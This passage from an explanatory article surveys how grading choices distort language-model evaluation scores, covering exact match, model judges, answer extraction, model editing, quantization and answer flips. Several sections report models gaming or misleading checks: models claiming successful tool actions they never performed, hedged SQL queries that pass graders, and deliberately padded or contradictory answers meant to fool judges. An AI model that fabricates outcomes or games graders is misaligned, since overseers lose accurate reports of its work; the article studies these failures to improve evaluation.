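Both criteria gave scores that were too low, even substring match, which is usually considered lenient. A likely reason is that the models were told to give only a concise answer with no explanation, which left little room for extra candidate answers. Because there were only 26 wrong answers, any false acceptance rate from about 2% to 24% for substring match would fit the data.

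A looser string rule can fix only some of the false rejections, because some reference lists were faulty. The researchers audited the references for 52 questions and found 11 lists partly wrong. For example, the reference for a question about where a river begins and ends gave only the end.

### How grading errors can reverse a decision

The same study examined one decision that depends on grades, the choice of a rule for assigning confidence to a model's answers. A model can output a probability that its answer is correct, and a system can withhold answers with low probabilities. These probabilities are often inaccurate, so developers compare several rules. They may use the model's probability unchanged, adjust it with a curve fitted to graded answers, or give every answer the same confidence. They keep the rule with the lowest *Brier score*, the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence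 and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The researchers fitted and chose confidence rules using only exact-match grades, then tested them on the 141 answers in the table. Under exact match, the chosen rules had a Brier score 0.239 lower than raw confidence, a large improvement. Under the human labels, their score was 0.103 higher than raw confidence, with a 95% interval from 0.033 to 0.166. Both comparisons used the same answers and stated confidences.

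With a confidence threshold of 0.8, a system using the wrongly chosen rules would have withheld 57.4 more correct answers per 100 than one using raw confidence, but only 7.8 more wrong ones.

A short piece of algebra explains the reversal. Let rules A and B give an answer the confidences pA and pB, let y be the human label and let s be the grader's grade. Against the grade, the squared errors of the two rules differ by

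(pA − s)² − (pB − s)² = pA² − pB² − 2s(pA − pB).

Only the last term contains s, so using s in place of y changes the difference by −2(pA − pB)(s − y). Averaged over all the answers, this gives

shift in the comparison = −2 × average of (pA − pB)(s − y),

where a negative shift favours rule A. Each grading error therefore counts in proportion to how much the two rules disagree about that answer. Errors on answers where the rules agree have no effect.

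In one case from the pilot, exact match rejected a correct answer. An adjusted rule had given that answer a confidence of 0.72, and the model had given it 1.00. The confidence gap is −0.28 and the grading error is −1, so this answer contributes −0.56 to the average, in favour of the adjusted rule. Exact match rejected 48 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so every error favoured whichever rule had less confidence in the answer. The full shift was −0.342 (from +0.103 to −0.239). The identity implies that the chosen rules gave the 48 rejected answers about 0.50 less confidence than the model did, on average.

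A grader's overall accuracy does not determine whether it will lead to a wrong decision. On a larger set of 193 pilot answers, substring match led to the same wrong choice as exact match, which was to use an adjusted rule instead of raw confidence. Model judges led to the right choice on that set. Their errors have a random part and a systematic part. Averaging R independent runs divides the standard deviation of the random part by √R but leaves the systematic part unchanged.

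The evidence for the reversal is limited. When the researchers repeated the procedure on 255 new questions, the adjusted rule again did better under exact match, and raw confidence again did better under human labels. But the difference under human labels was only 0.017, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.060. The identity holds for any set of answers, but it is still uncertain how often it leads to a wrong choice in practice.

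### Nine graders on 998 answers

The researchers also built a grader called FactForm and compared it with eight others. A model that sees only the question searches Wikipedia and writes a short factual note. A judge then fills in a form recording whether the response commits to one answer, whether that answer matches a reference, whether the note supports it and whether it contains a serious error. A program converts the form into a score between 0 and 1. Answers that match a reference normally get full credit, so the note mainly affects the scores of answers that don't match.

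The test used 998 answers that five older systems had given to trivia and search questions. The researchers sealed all the grades before people labelled 400 of the answers, including all 167 on which FactForm disagreed with a judge given only the references. The researchers weighted the labels to represent all 998 answers.

Some of the graders give partial credit, so the table reports average scores. The lenient error is the average score given to wrong answers, and the strict error is the average credit withheld from correct ones. For a grader that gives only 0 or 1, these are the false acceptance and false rejection rates. The balanced error is the average of the lenient and strict errors, which for such a grader equals (1 − J)/2.

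| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Word-overlap F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.368 |
| Substring match | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 |
| BEM (small trained model) | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 |
| PEDANTS (small trained model) | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.241 |
| Judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| Judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 |
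| Judge, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

The string rules and the judges were mostly too strict, while BEM and PEDANTS, which are trained to recognise equivalent answers, were mostly too lenient. Exact match rejected 82% of correct answers, up from 42% in the pilot. One reason may be that these systems often replied in full sentences, such as "The largest city in Ohio is Columbus."

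That answer also shows where FactForm gains its advantage. The reference list had Cleveland, which is no longer Ohio's largest city, so exact match and the correct-or-incorrect judge both gave the answer zero. FactForm's note supported Columbus. According to the human labels, about 30% of the sampled answers that the dataset marked incorrect were factually right. On answers marked correct, the simple judge had a lower balanced error than FactForm (0.192 against 0.244). Extra evidence therefore helps most when references are incomplete or out of date, but it can also cause errors. A loosely worded note about wind speeds led FactForm to accept 9 as the Beaufort number for a gale, where the reference was 8.

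FactForm's lead also depends on which model does the judging. The results above use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra instead, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071 and the three ordinary judges' errors were each about 0.05, on the 285 labelled answers that all four scored. The intervals for these differences included zero.

Cohen's kappa between the two annotators was 0.85 on the randomly chosen answers but only 0.50 on those where FactForm and the judges disagreed, which matter most for comparing them. When the annotators disagreed, FactForm kept its lead under DeepSeek whichever annotator's label the researchers used.

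The annotators also did not require a committed final answer, and accepted any response that answered the question without a serious factual error. FactForm classed about 2% of the responses as offering several candidate answers and gave them little credit, but the annotators judged 69% of these correct. A grader that requires one committed answer would count those judgments as false acceptances, even though the disagreement is about criteria rather than facts.

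### Finding the answer in a long response

The longer a response is, the more its score depends on how the answer is extracted. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, studied this with LAMBDA, a system in which one language model writes and runs data-analysis code and another checks for errors. They gave it 153 questions with single-number answers. Its output mixes code, tables, commentary and suggestions for further analysis, so a program may have trouble finding the correct number even when it is there.

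The baseline takes the last number in the output as the answer. The improved method divides the output into blocks and scores each by the words it shares with the question, adding a bonus for phrases such as "the answer is". It then finds the number in the highest-scoring block that is closest to the reference and accepts the response if that number is within 2%. If this fails, GPT-4o-mini reads the full output, picks out the final answer and compares it with the reference, allowing a 3% difference. A human reviewer found that 72 of the 153 answers matched the reference.

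| Grader | Correct answers accepted, of 72 | Sensitivity | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last number | 19 | 26% | 12.4% |
| Best block | 62 | 86% | 40.5% |
| Best block, then model judge | 70 | 97% | 45.8% |
| Human reviewer | 72 | | 47.1% |

Changing the extraction rule more than tripled the score, although LAMBDA's output stayed the same. The 97% figure comes from the two graders combined, because the judge reviewed only the answers that the strict grader had rejected.

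The better rule still made mistakes. One question asked for the probability that a borrower had a mortgage or owned a home, and LAMBDA correctly printed 0.61, along with the first rows of a table with 55 columns. The extraction rule selected a block of code that rounded the result to two decimal places, took the 2 from that instruction and marked the answer wrong. GPT-4o-mini found the 0.61. In a separate run of the same question, the output had a slightly different layout and the strict grader passed it.

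The strict grader also uses the reference to decide which number counts as the answer. If the chosen block contains two or three numbers, the response passes if any of them matches the reference, so a response that hedged between 6 and 8 would be marked correct whether the reference was 6 or 8. Zheng and Hsu saw no false acceptances among the 81 answers that did not match, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. This may be partly because LAMBDA received a follow-up request for a single number whenever its output had no clear answer or more than three candidates.

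Those follow-up requests, made in 98 of the 153 tasks, are a separate intervention because they change the response being graded. On the outputs from before the requests, sensitivity was 24% for the strict grader and 35% with the judge. In most of these cases, the judge could not find a final number in the earlier output either, so sensitivity was low partly because LAMBDA had not stated an answer, as well as because the graders missed answers.

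One person did all the human labelling and could see the automated grades during the first stage of review. This probably matters little for the increase from 19 to 62 accepted answers, because an answer is usually easy to check once someone has found it. It is a greater concern for the finding that there were no false acceptances, since a reviewer who knows that a grader has passed an answer may be less inclined to look for a fault.

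### Extraction and equivalence in mathematics

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) applied three scorers, or graders, to the same responses from two Qwen3 models, with eight responses to each problem in MATH-500 (500 competition-style problems). The post separates the effect of how a scorer finds the answer in a response from the effect of how it compares that answer with the reference.

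The simplest scorer looks for a line beginning "Answer:" and compares strings after standardising some of the notation. The prompt specified that line, but Qwen3 had been trained to put final answers in a box, using a formatting command, and often left the line out. A second scorer also checks the box. The third, the math_verify library, uses its own extraction rules and checks for symbolic equivalence.

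| Model | "Answer:" line, strings | Line or box, strings | math_verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |

The 8B model's scores vary by nearly 78 points depending on the grading method. Extracting the boxed answer accounts for 59.6 points, and replacing string comparison with math_verify accounts for another 18.2. String comparison had rejected answers equivalent to the reference, such as 0.5 for 1/2, 2√2 for √8, and x² − 2x + 1 for (x − 1)².

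Changing the scorer also changed the ranking. The 14B model led by 16.5 points under the simplest rule but trailed by 6.4 points when the scorer also read the box. Its lead under the simplest rule came from writing the requested line more often, which reflects better instruction following rather than better mathematics.

No person checked the grades, so the post can't show how many of the answers math_verify accepted were wrong. Algebraic equality can also be too lenient. If a problem asks for x² − 2x + 1 in factored form, a model that merely repeats the expression has not answered the question, but the expression equals the reference answer.

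The post then tested versions of the two models that had been trained further to shorten their reasoning. The training also led them to use simpler notation and to end more often with the requested line and no box.

| Scorer | Qwen3-8B before | after | change | Qwen3-14B before | after | change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line, strings | 18.55% | 84.97% | +66.4 | 35.05% | 84.17% | +49.1 |
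| Line or box, strings | 78.15% | 85.70% | +7.6 | 71.73% | 84.55% | +12.8 |
| math_verify | 96.35% | 93.00% | −3.4 | 94.53% | 91.00% | −3.5 |

The same training looks like a huge improvement, a moderate one or a small decline, depending on the scorer. Evaluators do need to use one scorer for both versions, as the post advises, but its data show that the comparison can still be wrong because the scorer's error rate can differ between versions. The math_verify library could not read some answers written without a box, such as names and letters, and the trained models wrote more of these. A second pass that also reads the "Answer:" line raised the trained 14B model's score by 5.5 points and the original models' scores by at most 0.7. With that correction, the 14B model's 3.5-point decline becomes a gain of 1.2 to 1.9 points, and the 8B model's decline shrinks to less than one point.

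Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found smaller effects when they changed only the comparison rule. They graded answers to 262 of the harder MATH-500 problems under three rules. The strict rule required identical text apart from surrounding spaces, and the standard rule ignored differences in mathematical typesetting. The lenient rule also treated a/b as equal to a typeset fraction and made degree signs optional. The table shows scores after several copies of a model debated their answers.

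| Comparison rule | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 69.0% | 76.0% | 7.0 |
| Standard | 74.9% | 81.3% | 6.4 |
| Lenient | 77.8% | 88.0% | 10.2 |

Gemini led under every rule, but its lead was largest under the lenient one because it used non-standard formats more often. Closer comparisons depended more on the rule. Under the strict rule, GPT-4.1 scored 0.9 points higher after debate than after reviewing its own answer, but it scored 1.8 points lower under the standard rule and 1.6 points lower under the lenient one. Differences this small on 262 problems could be noise, but an evaluator who used only one rule would have missed the reversal.

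### How close a number has to be

The competing expressions in the mathematics examples are exactly equal, but many factual questions ask for quantities where a slightly inaccurate answer is still useful. Someone then has to decide how much error to allow. The original SimpleQA judge required numbers to match the reference to its last significant figure. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule in SimpleQA Verified by writing an acceptable range into each numerical reference where approximation made sense.

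The new ranges required exact answers for small counts and for quantities that are exact by nature, such as mathematical constants. These two groups made up 44% of the numerical reference answers. Most medium-sized quantities got a margin of about 1%, and very large ones about 5%. On the same 1,073 questions, the new ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's headline score from 56.5 to 58.4.

Some of the newly accepted answers are easy to defend. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578 and the response was 2,111,532, which is 46 fewer. Although the question says "exact", few readers would conclude that the model did not know the answer.

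The new rule's verdict is more doubtful on a question about the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour, which has a reference of 105 km and an accepted range of 103 to 107. The model answered that the organisers shortened the route to 103 km because of extreme heat, and the new rule marks this correct. The range extends about 2% on each side of the reference, wider than the usual 1% for a number of this size, so a specific claim about a changed route is accepted as a rounding difference.

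Human labels cannot settle every case like this. A person can confirm that 103 differs from 105, but whether the difference matters depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. A response's wording can also affect its grade. If the reference is 120,000, with a range from 118,000 to 122,000, the instructions classify "100k" as incorrect but "around 100k" as not attempted. A model that adds "around" to its wrong numbers would avoid some penalties under a metric that penalizes incorrect answers more than unattempted ones.

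### Multiple choice, judging and matching

Another choice is whether the grader sees a reference answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) compared multiple-choice tests, model judges without a reference answer, and model judges with one. They call the last method *answer matching*.

The first test used hard problems from the MATH dataset, answered by Qwen2.5-7B. The true grades came from a rule-based check of the written answers. The table gives each method's agreement with those grades as Scott's π, which, like Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

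| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Probability the model assigns to each option | 0.07 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v3 judging without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matching against the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 matching against the reference | 0.98 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter model given reference answers agreed with the true grades far better than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek v3 did without them. Matching an answer to a reference is usually easier, since a judge without a reference has to know how to solve the problem. But if a question asks for any network with a certain property, checking the property can be easier than deciding whether two networks are the same.

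In the multiple-choice rows, the model sees the options before answering, so the low agreement reflects a change in its behaviour as well as a change in grading. On MATH, 85% of the disagreements were questions that the model got right with options but wrong without them. A model can compare or eliminate options even when it can't produce the answer itself. Chandak and colleagues also trained a small model to choose from the options without seeing the questions. It chose correctly on 41% of MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give 10%.

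When the model accepted or rejected each option separately, its measured accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. These similar averages concealed that the two methods often marked different questions correct (their agreement, measured by π, was 0.43).

For questions answered in words, Chandak and colleagues graded four models' responses to MMLU-Pro and to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Matching models agreed with the human grades about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other. Judges without a reference did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest judge's errors were accepting wrong answers. In the nine-grader test, judges given a reference list erred mainly by rejecting correct answers. Whether a model judge is lenient or strict therefore depends heavily on the information it is given.

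On GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points when models had to write their own answers, and several models changed rank. These results cover only questions that the graders considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single correct answer. That left 493 of the 800 sampled MMLU-Pro questions and 126 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague responses or lists of candidates.

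Chandak and colleagues' near-perfect results for matching seem to conflict with *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, where judges that had the reference answers failed to give 16% to 20% of the credit that correct answers deserved. Much of the difference probably comes from the human labels. Chandak and colleagues' graders compared each response with the reference, because few people could check graduate-level science unaided. The annotators in the FactForm test did not see the references and looked up the facts themselves. If a reference says that Cleveland is Ohio's largest city, a matcher's rejection of "Columbus" counts as correct when the human grader follows the reference, but as an error when the human looks up current populations.

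## Declines and failures that a lenient criterion missed

An earlier section used invented numbers to show how hedging can hide a fall in accuracy. Researchers have found real cases in which a task looked finished, or a model looked unharmed, until they applied a stricter criterion.

### Keywords without actions

In *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools*, Shanto and Ramanan (2026) tested an assistant for zero-knowledge proofs. These cryptographic proofs show that a computation on private data is correct without revealing the data. The user types a request in plain English, and a language model has to call the right software tool. A complete job has four steps: create the proof, check its status, download it and verify it.

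The automatic check for task completion looked for expected keywords in the model's reply and failed replies that contained certain banned words. For example, a request to create a proof passed if the reply contained "submitted" and did not report an "error". The check ignored whether the model had called any tool. It counted Mistral Small 3.2 as completing all four steps in five runs out of five, but the log of tool calls showed that the model completed them in none. The model never requested a download, and it told the user that it lacked the tools to verify a proof. The check also passed the statement "you cannot download the proof until the job is done" in runs with no successful download.

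The same check passed five of seven replies in which a model had invented an outcome. In 5 of 10 download steps under one configuration, Llama 3 8B reported a successful download without calling a tool. A separate faithfulness measure missed all seven invented outcomes because it compares replies with tool output, and there was no tool output in these cases. Seven cases among more than 6,000 queries barely affect an average, so only a search for success claims without a tool call would find them.

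Checking only whether the model called a tool can also be a lenient criterion. The system labelled a reply as backed by the proof software whenever the model had called a tool, even if the call failed. In 252 replies, the model had asked the wrong part of the system about a job, received a "not found" error and stopped. All 252 carried the label, including 102 that wrongly told the user the job did not exist.

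### Queries that cover both meanings

Hedging is easier to recognise in a sentence than in a database query. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on translating questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. About half of the questions were ambiguous, and the model could ask a simulated user what they meant before answering. The grader ran the model's query and compared the result with that of the query the user intended, but it accepted extra columns.

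Suppose a university database stores a personal and an institutional email address for each student, and a user asks for the students' emails. A query that returns both columns passes whichever address the user wanted, so the model can pass without asking which one they meant. The benchmark calls ambiguity between fields with similar names "lexical overlap". The grader marked 4,333 answers in this category correct, and 1,295 of them (29.9%) were hedges like this. In every other category of ambiguous question, hedges made up at most 0.8% of the answers marked correct.

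The table shows what happens to five of the ten models when hedges count as wrong. It covers 158 lexical-overlap conversations per model, in which the prompt named the type of ambiguity.

| Model | Number of hedges | Score if hedges are wrong | Score if hedges are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 29 | 64.6% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22 | 66.5% | 80.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 14 | 68.4% | 77.2% |
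| Qwen3.8-Flash | 13 | 75.3% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 73.4% | 75.3% |

Qwen3.5 falls from second place to eighth, and Qwen2.5-32B rises to second. Many of the models are only a few points apart, so their exact order means little with 158 conversations each, but Qwen3.5's 18-point drop in score is hard to attribute to chance.

Crediting hedges as correct also understated one of the study's main findings, that models lose accuracy by answering without asking. On one of the two datasets, telling models the correct type of ambiguity raised their accuracy on ambiguous questions by 10.9 points over letting them rely on their own diagnosis. The gain was 15.2 points when hedges were counted as wrong, because models hedged more when they had only their own diagnosis.

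A user who receives both email addresses can pick the right one, so these answers have some use. They are false acceptances only because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model finds out what the user wants.

A lucky guess can earn credit in a similar way. Each ambiguous question appears twice, from two users who mean different things by it, so a model that always assumes the same meaning can be right half the time. Sullutrone and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model gave both users the right query without hedging. The table shows results for two kinds of ambiguity, averaged over the two datasets, from runs where the models relied on their own diagnosis.

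| Type of ambiguity | Accuracy on single questions | Both users served |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment ("professors and students in engineering") | 40.3% | 8.7% |
| Scope (whether "each" or "all" refers to individuals or the group) | 47.7% | 10.5% |

### Answers cut off before the mistake

Model editing tries to change a single fact in a trained model without retraining it. Papers on editing methods have reported success rates close to 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct wrong answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, then graded the edited model as an ordinary question-answering system. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the grading that editing papers normally use.

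The usual grading has two features that depend on knowing the answer in advance. In the first, *teacher forcing*, the evaluator appends the reference answer to the question and has the model predict every token (a word or part of a word) in a single pass, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains. The model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if its own predictions for them were wrong, so one mistake cannot lead to others. The second, truncation, cuts the output to the length of the reference answer and ignores whatever would have come next.

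Yang and colleagues measured the effect of truncation separately, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. In the table, the models generate text without teacher forcing, and GPT-4o-mini judges it. The columns in each pair differ only in where the output ends.

| Editing method | Question only, cut to length | Question only, full answer | With instructions, cut to length | With instructions, full answer |
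|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 20.2% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| ROME | 95.4% | 47.8% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| MEMIT | 88.6% | 46.1% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
| GRACE | 99.2% | 30.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 70.0% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 10.8% |

When the prompt contained only the question, truncation inflated scores by 42 to 80 points. Teacher forcing had a smaller effect, and removing it lowered scores by 8 to 38 points when the prompt included instructions. Replacing the usual token-matching metric with a judge lowered scores by at most 11 points.

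One question asks when April Fools' Day ends at noon, and the reference is "April 1st". An edited model wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd, and truncating this to the length of the reference leaves "April 1st", which matches. Another model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics by repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Yang and colleagues also count repetition as an error, but this model named the right person. The 38.5% may understate how often an edit changed the fact, though it correctly shows that the edited model is hard to use.

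The lenient grading also hid large differences between methods. On Llama 2, GRACE scored 98.3% and ROME 95.5% under the usual lenient grading, but under the stricter grading GRACE scored 1.2% and ROME 58.5%.

### Compressed models that keep the word and lose the meaning

Developers often compress a model by *quantization*, which stores its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 27 compressed models on 429 rare English words. In one task, the model had to write sentences containing a given word, and it passed if the word appeared. In the other, it had to define the word in one sentence, and a program compared the definition with a list of accepted synonyms.

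At the heaviest compression, about 2.6 bits per weight, every model with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of the definitions it had previously got right. The loss on the sentence task was typically several times smaller. Before compression, Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. After compression, it answered that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, but it still used the word in every sentence it was supposed to, including one about taking a dirge through Europe to visit interesting cities.

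The two numbers come from different tasks, and part of the gap could arise because defining a word is harder than copying it from the prompt. To check this, the researchers repeated the tests with 100 common words. Performance fell more on rare words than on common ones in all eight small models, and the difference was significant in six. The losses were mostly limited to small models under heavy compression. Most models above about 3 billion parameters could still define the words, and a widely used 4-bit format caused no clear loss in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

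Developers often check a compressed model by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, but this check can also miss the problem. Compression raised the perplexity of two models by similar amounts, 44.7% and 47.6%, but the first lost 3.6% of its definitions and the second 43.6%. Singh and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of compressed multilingual models by Marchisio and others. In that study, Japanese scores on automatic benchmarks fell by an average of 1.7%, while human ratings of the models' answers to realistic prompts fell by 16.0%.

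### Answers that change while accuracy holds

A compressed model can also match the original's accuracy while getting different questions right. *Answer flips* are questions on which one version is right and the other wrong. If a is the share of questions that go from right to wrong and b the share that go from wrong to right, then

change in accuracy = b − a,

share of flips = a + b.

When a model is compressed, it may lose some correct answers and gain others. Equal losses and gains cancel out in the change in accuracy, but both count toward the share of flips, meaning questions that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a model and a compressed version of it. The typical share of flips was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons, the two versions had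 exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

In the most extreme of Singh's own tests, two methods of compressing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 school arithmetic problems. Moving from one to the other turned 9.12% of the answers from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right. Flips also determine how many questions an evaluator needs to show that two versions are equally accurate. For an 80% chance of confirming that two truly equal versions differ by less than a margin m, the number is

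n = (a + b) × (2.49 / m)².

With 17.66% flips and a margin of 2 points, the test would need about 2,730 questions, nearly three times as many as it had. Drawing a different sample of the text used to tune the compression changed which method performed better in five of eight comparisons.

Flips alone do not show that a model has become worse. If a model is close to undecided on a question, a tiny change to its weights can turn a wrong answer right as well as a right answer wrong, and the gains are as real as the losses. Evaluators can count the flips between two runs of the original model as a baseline. Still, there is some evidence that many flips are a warning sign. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), the 2024 study by Dutta and others that introduced the measure found that models with many flips also wrote worse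 free-form answers, as judged by GPT-4. Some compressed models change very few answers. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) found that 4-bit compression changed only 265 of 9,000 answers to questions about images.

### Right once or right every time

Most benchmarks count a question as solved after one correct answer, which is weak evidence that the model would get it right again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) introduces 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, and a model judge graded the answers against a reference.

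The lenient measure is the share of single answers that are correct. The strict one draws four of the six answers to each variant at random and requires all 16 to be correct. If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that gives five correct answers out of six therefore gets 5/15, or one third, for that question. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the family's score. One mistake in 24 answers leaves single-answer accuracy at 96% but cuts the family's consistency score to 33%.

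| Model | Single answers correct | Four of four correct, one question | 16 of 16 correct, whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right and averaged 85.8% on whole families. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 6.6 points to 29.4.

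Inconsistency explains only part of these drops. GPT-6.2 Astra's score hardly changes when it has to answer the same question correctly four times, so it mostly fails the same few questions every time. Its score drops to 92.4% when questions are grouped in families of four, because one wrong answer fails the whole family. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

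Requiring 16 correct answers in a row is also severe. A model with an independent 99% chance of getting each answer right would pass only 85% of families. The questions are also harder for models than ordinary easy ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model in their test panel had failed. People answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and all four people who tried a question got it right in 86 of the 136 cases.

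Grader errors add up as model errors do. Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the rejected answers, and it flagged about 3% of them as possibly correct, or 0.3% of all answers. If these were all false rejections and were spread evenly, they would cause nearly 5% of families to fail. The review did not cover accepted answers, so it could not find false acceptances, which would make models look more reliable than they are.

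In 132 of the failures, models made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. According to the model that classified the errors, 42 of these responses reached the correct result but then gave a different final answer. A substring search through the whole response would probably have marked those 42 as correct.

### Abstentions and confident errors

Plain accuracy gives zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so it cannot show whether a model has started guessing. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. After an update, it still answers 60 correctly but gets the other 40 wrong. Its accuracy remains 60%, but it now makes four times as many errors.

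One remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k. A model that has a probability c of being right expects

c − k(1 − c)

points from answering, which is above zero only if c is greater than k/(1 + k). To encourage answers only above a confidence of t, the evaluator sets k = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With a penalty of 1, the model in the example falls from 50 points to 20. The harmonic mean that SimpleQA Verified uses also registers the change, falling from 70.6 to 60.

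The right penalty for declining to answer depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Humanity's First Exam treats refusals as failures because its questions are harmless and basic. This lowered Claude Opus 5.5's family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. In ABISS, some questions have no answer in the database, and the correct response is to explain what is missing. Models that wrote a query anyway often wrote a convincing one. When a question depended on a definition the database lacked, such as what counts as a "gold badge", 64% of the queries contained a number the model had made up. Most of those queries returned data, so a user would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

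Graders can also be too lenient with abstentions. Sullutrone and colleagues submitted the same generic sentence for every unanswerable question, saying that the database lacked the necessary information. The judges accepted it for more than 96% of the questions that had nothing to do with the database. For questions that required missing outside knowledge, where a good response would have said what was missing, they accepted it 34.2% of the time on one dataset and 19.5% on the other.

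Another approach uses a confidence score to decide which answers need human review. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared several such scores on about 10,700 answers from a 2-billion-parameter model. The model's own stated confidence had a *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, of only 0.07, tied for the lowest. But at a threshold of 0.5 it let through nearly every answer, and 82% of those were correct, barely more than the 80% without any filter. A small classifier that read the model's internal state had a much higher calibration error, 0.22, yet 95% of the answers it let through were correct, and it kept 76% of the correct answers. Per 1,000 answers, about 32 errors reach the user with the classifier, compared with roughly 175 with the model's stated confidence.

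For most of these questions, an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference or had a word-overlap F1 of at least 0.8. An answer that names the right candidate alongside a wrong one can therefore count as correct, and the classifier may give it high confidence because it was trained on the same labels. Any such answers would make the 95% too high.

### Whether model judges reward hedging

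Programs that searched for words or columns accepted most of the hedges and empty successes above. A model judge with a reference answer is more likely to detect that a response contradicts itself. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer exam questions normally and in three manipulated ways. In the manipulated versions, the models padded their answers, offered several candidates when unsure, or gave the correct answer early and contradicted it later. Two of the four judges were the same models that wrote the answers, although four separate models would have been ideal.

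The manipulated answers generally scored lower than the normal ones. The main exception was the smallest judge, Gemma 2 2B, which gave inflated scores on graduate-level science questions and sometimes accepted every answer in a group.

Hedging, or offering several candidate answers, raised grades less often under right-or-wrong grading than on a scale from 0 to 1. On the science questions, it turned a rejection into an acceptance in at most 9.4% of cases. On the scale, it raised the score in 13% to 49% of cases. Part of this difference arises because even a rise of a tenth of a point on the scale counts as a success. But when Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answers, the hedged ones also averaged slightly higher on the scale in seven of eight comparisons, so partial credit can reward hedging a little.

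Hedging also changed the content of the answers, so a lower average does not prove that the judges caught the hedges. In one example, the normal answer gave the wavelengths as one-ninth as long, while the hedged one said only that they were shorter by a factor related to the atomic number. A judge could reject the hedged answer as vague without having to deal with competing answers. The contradictory answers are a better test. All of them had to include the correct answer, which their writers were given, so a substring search would usually accept them, although none settled on it. Even here, scoring below normal answers is a weak standard. A judge that accepted 50% of normal answers and 40% of contradictory ones would meet it, even though it should have rejected all the contradictory ones.

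### Declines that a strict criterion invented

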